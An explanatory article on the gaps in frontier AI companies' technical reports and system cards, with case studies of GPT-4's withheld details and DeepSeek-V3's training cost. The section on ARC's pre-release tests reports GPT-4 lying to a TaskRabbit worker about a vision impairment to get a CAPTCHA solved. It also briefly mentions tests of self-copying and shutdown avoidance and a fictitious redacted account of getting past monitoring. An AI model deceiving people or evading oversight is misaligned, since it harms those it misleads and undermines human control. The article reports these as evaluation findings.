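# What frontier AI companies leave out of their technical reports, and how the gaps shape public understanding

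## The documents that accompany a model release, and the ways they can omit things

A frontier AI company builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm DeepSeek are among the best known. Most of their models are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks on a computer.

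When one of these companies releases a model, it also publishes documents about it. Most journalists first read the launch post, the web page that announces the release. The company usually also publishes longer documents with test results and an account of its safety work. It writes these documents itself and largely decides what goes in them. Outsiders depend on them heavily because much of what they want to know can't be learned by using the model, such as how large it is, what text it learned from, or how it did in tests of whether it can help someone make biological weapons. The documents can omit these details too, as OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did with the model's size and training data.

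### From the reviewed paper to the risk report

In scientific publishing, papers normally go through peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before a journal or conference publishes it, and the authors must answer their questions and fill gaps. Leading AI companies have mostly stopped doing this for their main models. OpenUK's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024) reports the view of two researchers who ranked models by openness that peer review has “almost completely fallen out of fashion”, replaced by blog posts with hand-picked examples or corporate papers with little detail. One of the two, Mark Dingemanse, complained of papers that look very technical but don't specify the data behind the system.

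The usual replacement is the technical report, which takes the form of a research paper but is published by the company itself, usually without outside review. Company researchers write it, and other researchers read it, including those who work for competitors. Many of the omissions are meant to keep information from those competitors.

DeepSeek's R1 model illustrates what peer review can add. The company posted a paper on it in January 2025, and a reviewed version appeared in the journal *Nature* that September. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety, and toned down language that made the model sound human. Many people suspected that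 R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not. DeepSeek still did not publish the training data itself. When the reviewed version appeared, the model had been out for eight months and users had downloaded it 10.9 million times.

Model cards came out of a different worry, that faults in commercial systems were coming to light only after release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. The nine authors, eight of them at Google, presented their proposal at a conference in January 2019. They wanted every released model to come with a one- to two-page record of what the model is, what people should and should not use it for, how its builders tested it, on what data, and with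 what results for different groups of people. Their sample card for a smile detector showed why results by group matter. When the detector judged that someone was smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other people, a difference that a single average would have hidden. They wrote for readers ranging from engineers and policymakers to people affected by a model's decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues gave companies wide discretion over what to disclose. They wrote that the section on the model's basic details should not be “a requirement to compromise private information or reveal proprietary training techniques”, and where the training data was proprietary they asked only for basic facts about its make-up. One of their two sample cards, for a program that detects toxic comments, lists the training data as proprietary and adds a line on where the comments came from. They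 gave no one the job of checking the cards, and said that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on “the integrity of the creator(s)”. They doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading results, and wanted outside audits alongside the cards. Developers have since adopted the format widely but filled it in unevenly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that more than 90 included the architecture, while safety tests were often mentioned but rarely described in depth.

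A model usually reaches the public inside a product, along with filters, instructions and other software. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. The same reasoning was behind the system card, which Meta introduced in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). The first card explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. Meta hoped that both experts and nonexperts would understand it, but warned that too much detail could help attackers reverse-engineer a system.

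OpenAI turned the format towards safety. In 2022 it issued a system card for its image generator DALL·E 2, which Fakier suggests in *System Cards Go Hard* was possibly the first to accompany a model. The *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) covered red teaming, in which outside experts tried to provoke harmful output, as well as tests for the main risks and the company's measures against them. Today a system card is a long document on a released model, mainly about safety tests, behaviour and safeguards. Company staff write it, though outside testers may supply results. Sidhpurwala and colleagues point to the evaluators METR and Apollo in OpenAI's case. Safety researchers use system cards, as do businesses deciding whether they can rely on a model.

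Companies use different names for these documents. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, Google prefers model cards, and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes". A Google model card may therefore contain information that OpenAI would put in a system card. Because the companies share no list of headings, a reader cannot easily notice when a section is missing.

The risk report, the newest type of document, is a company's periodic argument about how dangerous several of its models are. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the company's current policy. It is about a hundred pages long and assesses four dangers, including sabotage by AI models working inside an organisation and help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated each danger by weighing the abilities of its models, including those it ran only internally, against its security and monitoring. It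 rated the risk of sabotage, for example, as “very low but not negligible”.

Anthropic sets the rules for these reports in its safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model passes a threshold. The July 2026 version of this framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a new model comes out. Company specialists draft the report, colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. The policy requires outside review when the report covers models above a set level of ability and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI policy research institute GovAI, welcomed the added transparency and noted that the reports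 “still largely rely on self-reporting”.

### Scores, contamination and training compute

Most of the numbers in these documents are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, which people use to compare models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project to collect and interpret benchmark results, held 101,955 results for 5,816 models in June 2026.

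A score of 80% on a 500-question test depends partly on luck. If the questions are a sample of all those that could have been asked, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a rival's 82% may be higher only by chance. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to give confidence intervals where possible.

Test settings can change a model's score substantially. These settings include the version of the model, the tools it had (such as a search engine), the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, and the computation allowed per question. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any question in a set, independently on each try. With one try, its expected score is 20%. If the tester allows five tries and counts a question as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both results are honest, but readers can't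 interpret either one without knowing how many tries were allowed.

Weak test settings can also make a company look better, because a low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring. A tester who doesn't draw out a model's full abilities will underestimate the danger. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) still includes an October 2024 admission that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the model, and it had noted the limits in an internal report.

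Published accounts of testing often give little detail about the conditions of testing. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading models, some by the developers and some by independent testers. On each topic, a report received 0 points for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average was 1.15 for how the tests worked but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, including their computing budget and whether the model's safeguards were active. Only some reports described in detail the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The scores measure only the reporting, so a good test with a poor write-up would score badly.

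Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident, because companies collect training text from the web, where benchmarks circulate. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions were in the training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 60% of the other 400. It scores 340 out of 500, or 68%, and the extra eight points come from memory. A company can search its training data for the questions, though it may miss reworded copies. Outsiders usually cannot search the data, so they have to look for indirect signs, such as a lower score on newly written questions, and can rarely confirm what a company says about contamination.

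Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a company used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Outsiders want the figure because it allows a rough estimate of how many chips the company needed and what the training cost. For large language models a common approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters active per token, and D the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in which it processes text. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training program works out the correction. An invented model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³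 = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total size would overstate the computation. Anyone who knows two of the formula's three quantities can calculate the third, so a company that wants to keep its compute secret must also withhold the number of active parameters or the amount of training data. The formula covers a single training run and leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that came before it.

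### Five kinds of omission

No document can contain everything about a model. To call a gap an omission is to suppose that readers had some claim to the missing fact, perhaps because they need it to judge a score, or because the company had promised it. Such gaps fall into five kinds, here with fictitious examples:

1. A fact never stated. A company publishes a 90-page technical report on its new model and nowhere gives the number of parameters.
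2. A fact stated without the conditions needed to interpret it. A company reports 67% on a mathematics benchmark and leaves out that the model had five tries at each question.
3. A fact in the long document but missing from the launch post. A company notes on page 112 of its system card that the model often invents court cases, and recommends it to law firms in a launch post that lacks the warning.
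4. A document published after the release. A company opens its model to the public on 1 March and publishes the safety tests on 20 April.
5. A passage redacted from the public version. A company blacks out the paragraph of its risk report that explains how a tester got past its monitoring.

Outsiders will notice some of these omissions sooner than others. Redactions are the easiest to see, at least under Anthropic's policy, which commits the company to disclose each one and to aim for a brief justification. The contents page of its February 2026 report, for example, has an entry that reads “[Appendix redacted]”. Anyone can find what a launch post lacks by comparing two public documents. A late document is obvious once it appears, but by then customers have chosen the model and journalists have written their stories. Missing conditions take more expertise to notice, because the reader has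 to know what to ask. Warnings can lack them as well as scores. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) criticises safety sections which state that a model “may generate harmful content” without describing the tests or the failures observed. A fact that a company never states can stay hidden until an outsider finds a way to measure it or an employee reveals it.

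Companies often have good reasons for leaving something out. Few people would want a company to publish instructions for getting around its own safeguards, for example. Anthropic's policy allows redactions for legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, and leaves room for other grounds. But "confidential business information" can cover a trade secret or an embarrassment, and readers of the public version can't tell which. Anthropic therefore asks its outside reviewers to assess the redactions too, without revealing the redacted material.

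An omission is different from a false statement, though both can leave readers with much the same wrong idea. A company that measured 67% with five tries and reports only the score has made a true but incomplete statement, while one that measured 60% and reports 67% has made a false one. The omission alone is little evidence of intent, because someone may have chosen to hide the detail or simply not thought of it.

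Sometimes a company publishes a caveat and its readers drop it. If "five tries per question" appears under the chart in the launch post and a newspaper prints only the 67%, the newspaper is responsible for the omission. But if the caveat appears only on page 112 of the system card, the company left it out of the text that most journalists read first, and the omission belongs on the list above. A grey footnote is an intermediate case, because the company has published the condition but can expect few people to read it.

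## GPT-4: a technical report without the size, data or compute

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) ran to 98 pages, including a system card. OpenAI devoted much of it to test results, including scores on about thirty exams written for people, and was fairly open about test questions that had appeared in the training data. When an exam was affected, the company also scored GPT-4 without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. It disclosed that parts of one benchmark had been included in the training data by mistake, and dropped that benchmark. It also marked a 92% score in school mathematics with an asterisk and explained that GPT-4 had trained on some of that benchmark's practice problems.

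OpenAI wrote very little about the model itself. It said GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained to predict the next token in public data, such as internet text, and in data that OpenAI had licensed. The company then adjusted the model using people's ratings of its answers. On the second page, OpenAI said it would give no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset, training method “or similar”, briefly citing “the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models”.

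OpenAI had answered most of these questions about GPT-3 three years earlier. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of layers (96), the type of chip and the amount of training text (300 billion tokens). They listed five sources of text and the share of each, with filtered web pages making up 60%. They put the training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which a reader can check by allowing about 6 FLOP per parameter per token (6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 3.15 × 10²³). They also described a bug that had left some test questions in the training data, and explained that retraining the model would have cost too much.

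The GPT-3 paper had gaps too. Two of the five sources of training data were collections of books that the researchers called only Books1 and Books2. OpenAI also didn't release the model, which customers could use only through the company's servers. But OpenAI still published the numbers behind GPT-3, and it could have done the same for GPT-4 without releasing the model.

### Scaling graphs without the scale

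OpenAI did want to show one thing about GPT-4's training, that it could predict the result in advance. The measure was loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss. The exponent b is negative, so loss falls as compute grows, but never below c. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to the full amount of compute and predicted the final loss very accurately.

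The company made similar predictions for HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. The predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate. On the easiest problems, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

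Both graphs have training compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI divided every value by GPT-4's own compute, so that GPT-4 sits at 1 and a model with a thousandth of the compute at 0.001. A little algebra shows why this hides the scale completely. Call GPT-4's compute G and write x for C/G. The curve becomes

L = (aGᵇ)xᵇ + c

and since aGᵇ is only another constant, the curve fits the points equally well whether G is 10²⁴ or 10²⁶. Readers could see that the method worked across a ten-thousandfold range. They couldn't tell where the range began or ended, and researchers elsewhere couldn't compare the curve with their own to see whether OpenAI was getting more out of each operation.

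### The arguments over secrecy

The GPT-4 technical report gave competition and safety as reasons for withholding details, but didn't rank them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, did so when journalists asked. He told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that the secrecy was primarily because “it is simply a competitive environment” (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says …*). He also told James Vincent of The Verge that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to build, and that many other companies wanted to build the same thing. Safety was “not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side”, he said, though he expected that to change as models became able to do great harm (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). Anyone who had read only the technical report could easily have thought that safety already weighed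 as much as competition.

The competitive argument makes business sense, because a rival who knew GPT-4's size and the amount of training text could roughly estimate the cost of copying it. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to withhold such details but thought that doing so set a “bad precedent”.

Sutskever's safety argument was mostly against open-sourcing models, which means letting anyone download and run them. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, “We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong.” If AI was going to become extremely powerful, he said, it made no sense to open-source it. But hardly anyone had expected OpenAI to open-source GPT-4. Its critics were asking for facts about the model, and a would-be criminal can do nothing with a parameter count. Technical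 details could, however, help another laboratory build an equally dangerous model sooner, and Sutskever told Kahn that it would in future be important to limit what outsiders knew about how the models were made. That is a real safety concern, but it is a reason to keep the same secrets from the same rivals as OpenAI would for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell which concern explains the secrecy.

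Some observers suspected a third reason, which was legal risk. Companies had gathered much of their training text from the web, much of it copyrighted, and artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing the makers of image generators. Vincent asked Sutskever whether this risk was part of the reason. “Training data is technology,” Sutskever answered, and OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material. His silence doesn't show whether the data included any, but it does show how little outsiders could learn by asking when no law yet required companies to describe their training data.

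Ben Schmidt, a vice-president at the data company Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail. He gave the example of a self-driving car that had never trained in snow, which he wouldn't trust. Falcon worried that outside researchers would be unable to suggest fixes when GPT-4 went wrong. Others complained that they could no longer replicate the work. Sutskever agreed that there was “merit” in letting more people study the models, and pointed out that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access. But access lets researchers query the model without showing them what was in the training set, which is what Schmidt wanted to know. A summary by language, period and type of source would have given him much of what he needed without letting a rival rebuild the dataset.

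Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details. But she objected to a company making that decision alone and wanted independent third parties to be more involved. OpenAI had taken a small step towards this by saying in the technical report that it planned to show further details to outsiders who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. The company would still choose the advisers and make the decision.

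Much of the early commentary focused on the company's name. Schmidt wrote that “we can call it shut on ‘Open’ AI”, and Fortune (2023) quoted the founder of a German start-up who suggested asking whether OpenAI would consider a new name.

### Nine out of ten test takers

The results OpenAI published got much more attention than the complaints. The most famous was GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put that score at about the 90th percentile of test takers, and the older GPT-3.5's at about the 10th.

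A percentile means little unless readers know who the other test takers were, and OpenAI did not say. It described how it had worked out the percentiles for the other exams, but gave no source for the bar exam percentile. Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT, looked for one. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) explained that the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The researchers who had run the simulation for OpenAI wrote in a footnote to a draft paper that a chart from a recent sitting put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. Martínez found a chart that fits, from Illinois in February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

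Many people who fail the bar exam in July retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, and repeaters score much lower than first-time takers. The median score was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4 apparently scored higher than 90% of a group in which most people had already failed the exam.

Martínez compared the same score with three other groups. For July test-takers, he used the Illinois chart. For first-timers, he took the published national averages, assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and calculated the share of the curve below GPT-4's score. For qualified lawyers, he used only the part of that curve above the pass mark.

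| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

*Percentiles of GPT-4's score, as estimated by Martínez. His abstract and introduction give 48th, not 45th, for the whole exam among those who passed.*

The low essay figures fit OpenAI's own results on other written exams. GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams and at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the bar exam, GPT-4 matched the score OpenAI reported, 158 out of 200. The other 140 points are less certain because he had doubts about how the original researchers graded the essays.

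The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, as VnExpress reported in *Stellar or so-so?* His estimates for first-timers and qualified lawyers depend on his assumption about the bell curve, but the July figure comes straight from a chart of the same kind as the February one, and it is more than twenty points below OpenAI's. GPT-4 still passed, which GPT-3.5 had not come close to doing. But "passes the bar exam with a middling score" would have made a different story from the one that lawyers read in March 2023. Reporters covered Martínez's challenge within months, and again in 2024 after a journal published it, in articles such as Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*.

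### The worker and the CAPTCHA

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, examine early versions of the model. ARC tested whether it could copy itself, acquire money and avoid being shut down. OpenAI's system card describes one of the tests in a few lines. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. When prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

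OpenAI had disclosed some of the human involvement. It presented the episode as a task ARC had conducted and explained that ARC had connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. It also reported ARC's overall finding that the versions tested were ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without help. But the card left out how much the researchers had done in this test. ARC's fuller account showed that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had operated the website for the model, which could not use a browser. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, drew attention to these details in June 2023, three months after the story broke.

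By then most people knew the version in the headlines. In Vice's headline, GPT-4 hired an unwitting worker by pretending to be a human with poor eyesight. GPT-4 did lie, and the lie deserved attention because the model had worked out for itself that deceiving the worker would help. But this version left out the researcher at the keyboard and ARC's conclusion that the model was not good at this kind of task. OpenAI and the press share the blame for these omissions. Journalists could have found ARC's conclusion in the system card, but the card did not mention the researcher's suggestion.

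### Estimating the compute from outside

Outsiders soon tried to work out what OpenAI had withheld. The most detailed figures came in July 2023 from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry newsletter, which did not name its sources. It reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active for each token, and that OpenAI had trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. It also reported that the training took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, running at 32% to 36% of their top speed.

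These figures allow two estimates. From the model and its data, the usual approximation gives

6 × (2.8 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The other starts from the hardware. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. Taking the middle of each range, 34% of top speed and 95 days (about 8.2 million seconds), gives

25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

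The match is limited evidence that the figures are right, because both sets come from one leak, and whoever supplied them may have calculated some from the others. The leaked hardware ranges give 1.9 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that spread doesn't account for the chance that the leak itself is wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of computing in AI, estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would be nearly 70 times GPT-3's.

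The cost is even less clear. The leaked figures imply about 57 million chip-hours, which would cost $57 million at a dollar an hour. Asked in April 2023 whether training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was more than that. The two figures may not conflict, since Altman could have been including experiments and salaries, or using a higher price for the chips.

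If the estimate is about right, readers can also work out the compute figures missing from OpenAI's scaling graphs. The small models used to predict GPT-4's loss would each have used at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### The loss record of November 2026

Jakub Pachocki, one of the OpenAI researchers Kahn interviewed in 2023, told him that GPT-4's greater size and larger training set seemed to be part of why it made fewer mistakes, but gave no figures for either. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss values for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this would give competitors “a clearer picture of where we stand”. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern, whereas in 2023 OpenAI had cited safety, along with competition, as a reason to disclose less.

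Pachocki wanted AI companies to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to pass them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Stanciuc (2026) noted that he did not propose a first limit or a starting date. She also wrote that OpenAI was publishing these scores for the first time, which is nearly right, but one of the 2023 graphs had already shown GPT-4's loss on the company's own code.

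The published measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability p to "chocolate", which gives a loss of −ln p for that token. Log-perplexity is the average loss over all the tokens in a test text. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 at the point where models began to solve one open mathematical problem after another. These values mean that the models typically gave the correct next token a 37%, 40% and 47% chance, differences that look small beside the accompanying gains in capability.

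In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. METR had 13 models and left an unreleased one out of the fit.

The speed-up is surprising under OpenAI's own 2023 formula. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by a constant proportion, so the yearly improvement should get smaller. A speed-up means that OpenAI began to add compute much faster, found better methods or data, or both. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers the fairly ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years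 of saved-up research at once, with plenty of spare chips to run it on. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, only that METR should have considered it.

The measurements may also be flawed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for this. If a new tokenizer cut the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the text as well as before would have an 11% higher loss per token, about 1.01 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change like this would hide progress made before 2026 and make the later speed-up look sharper than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the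 graph may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test text was small. The text also comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so other companies can't test their models on it for comparison.

Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general ability. Anthropic responded on 4 December with a loss curve for its own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and noted that companies rarely share such data.

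Raschka welcomed the record as “great and rare transparency”, then asked for the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, where OpenAI had put dates. With the compute for each model, outsiders could begin to tell how much of the gains came from more chips and how much from better methods. They could also test gw's explanation against METR's numbers.

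## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: a training cost of $5.6 million and what it excluded

When DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, it published most of what OpenAI had withheld about GPT-4. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the number of parameters (671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens), the type and number of chips, and how long training took. Anyone could download the model. DeepSeek also put the training cost at $5.576 million, a figure that news outlets around the world were reporting a month later.

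### Two dollars an hour

DeepSeek calculated this figure by multiplying GPU-hours by a price, not by adding up bills. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with some functions slowed to comply with American export rules. The chips took 3.7 days, or about 180,000 GPU-hours, to process a trillion tokens, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Two much shorter stages followed.

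| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which shapes how it answers | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the $2 is an assumed rental price. At $3 an hour, the same training would have cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek wrote of "our cluster", so it may have paid no rent. A rental price roughly covers electricity and a share of the chips' cost for the hours used. It doesn't cover the up-front cost of buying the chips or the hours they are used for other work.

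Directly after the total, DeepSeek said the figure covered only the "official training" and left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without some feature to see whether the feature helps. DeepSeek described a few of these trials in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a later paper on its hardware. Before training V3 with faster, less precise arithmetic, DeepSeek tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and the $5.576 million excludes the cost of those tests.

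The figure also leaves out costs that the caveat doesn't mention, including hardware purchases, salaries, and the collection and cleaning of data. According to the hardware paper, a network with 2,048 connections costs about $9 million, which is more than the whole training figure even without the chips. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier point in V3's training, so the official run contained no large failures, but any failed attempts before it would fall under the research costs that the caveat excludes. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the table doesn't list the cost of making that model.

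### Checking the arithmetic

DeepSeek's numbers allow a check that outsiders could make on GPT-4 only with the help of a leak. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, pre-training V3 took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or roughly a sixth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. The 2.664 million GPU-hours come to 9.6 × 10⁹ seconds of chip time. How much the chips could have done in that time depends on the number format. They handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as the more precise 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for much of the work.

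| Peak speed of one chip, in operations a second | Most the chips could have done | Share needed for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10¹⁴ (16-bit, from DeepSeek's hardware paper) | 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 35% |
| 1.5 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit, as Epoch AI assumed) | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 23% |
| 2.0 × 10¹⁵ (8-bit, twice the 16-bit speed) | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 17% |

Real training never reaches peak speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. The 35% is close to the 32% to 36% in the leaked figures for GPT-4, which also use the 16-bit peak as the baseline. If DeepSeek had reported 400,000 GPU-hours, the number would have failed this check, because the training needs about 460,000 even at full 8-bit speed.

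Epoch AI made a similar calculation after some people accused DeepSeek of understating its costs. It found no evidence of understatement and thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. V3 consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, spread over different chips, so almost every token has to travel between chips repeatedly. Epoch AI roughly estimated that, without careful engineering, this traffic alone could easily have taken longer than the 55 days the whole run lasted.

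In its hardware paper, DeepSeek reported a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days and 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the GPU-hours given in the technical report.

The figures are consistent with each other, and the GPU-hours are physically plausible, but nearly all the figures come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can count the parameters in the published model, but they have to trust the company on the number of tokens and hours. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text for twice as long and then reported half of each number, the first check would give the same result. Outsiders also can't work out from these figures what DeepSeek actually paid for computing, or how many runs came before the one it counted.

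### One run against everyone else's budget

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. Over the following weekend the company's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store, and on Monday 27 January news outlets widely reported the training cost.

Many journalists attached V3's $5.6 million figure to the wrong model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that R1 had cost $5.6 million to train, and Scott Nover, writing for GZERO Media, put the cost of R1's computing power at $6 million. The Hill's *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* (2025) attributed the cost to DeepSeek's "latest models". DeepSeek had not yet published any cost for R1. The error was small because R1's extra training turned out to be cheap, but nobody could have known that from the V3 report.

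The comparisons misled readers more, because they set the notional rent for about two months of computing against years of spending on buildings, chips, research and staff. An article in Fortune (2025) called the $5.6 million "peanuts" next to the billions that American technology companies had put into AI. The next day, Confino (2025) used the same word for the same comparison in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*. The New York Sun's *China's Bargain-Basement DeepSeek Deep Sixes Artificial Intelligence Stocks on Wall Street* compared $6 million with a $500 billion plan to build infrastructure for OpenAI over four years.

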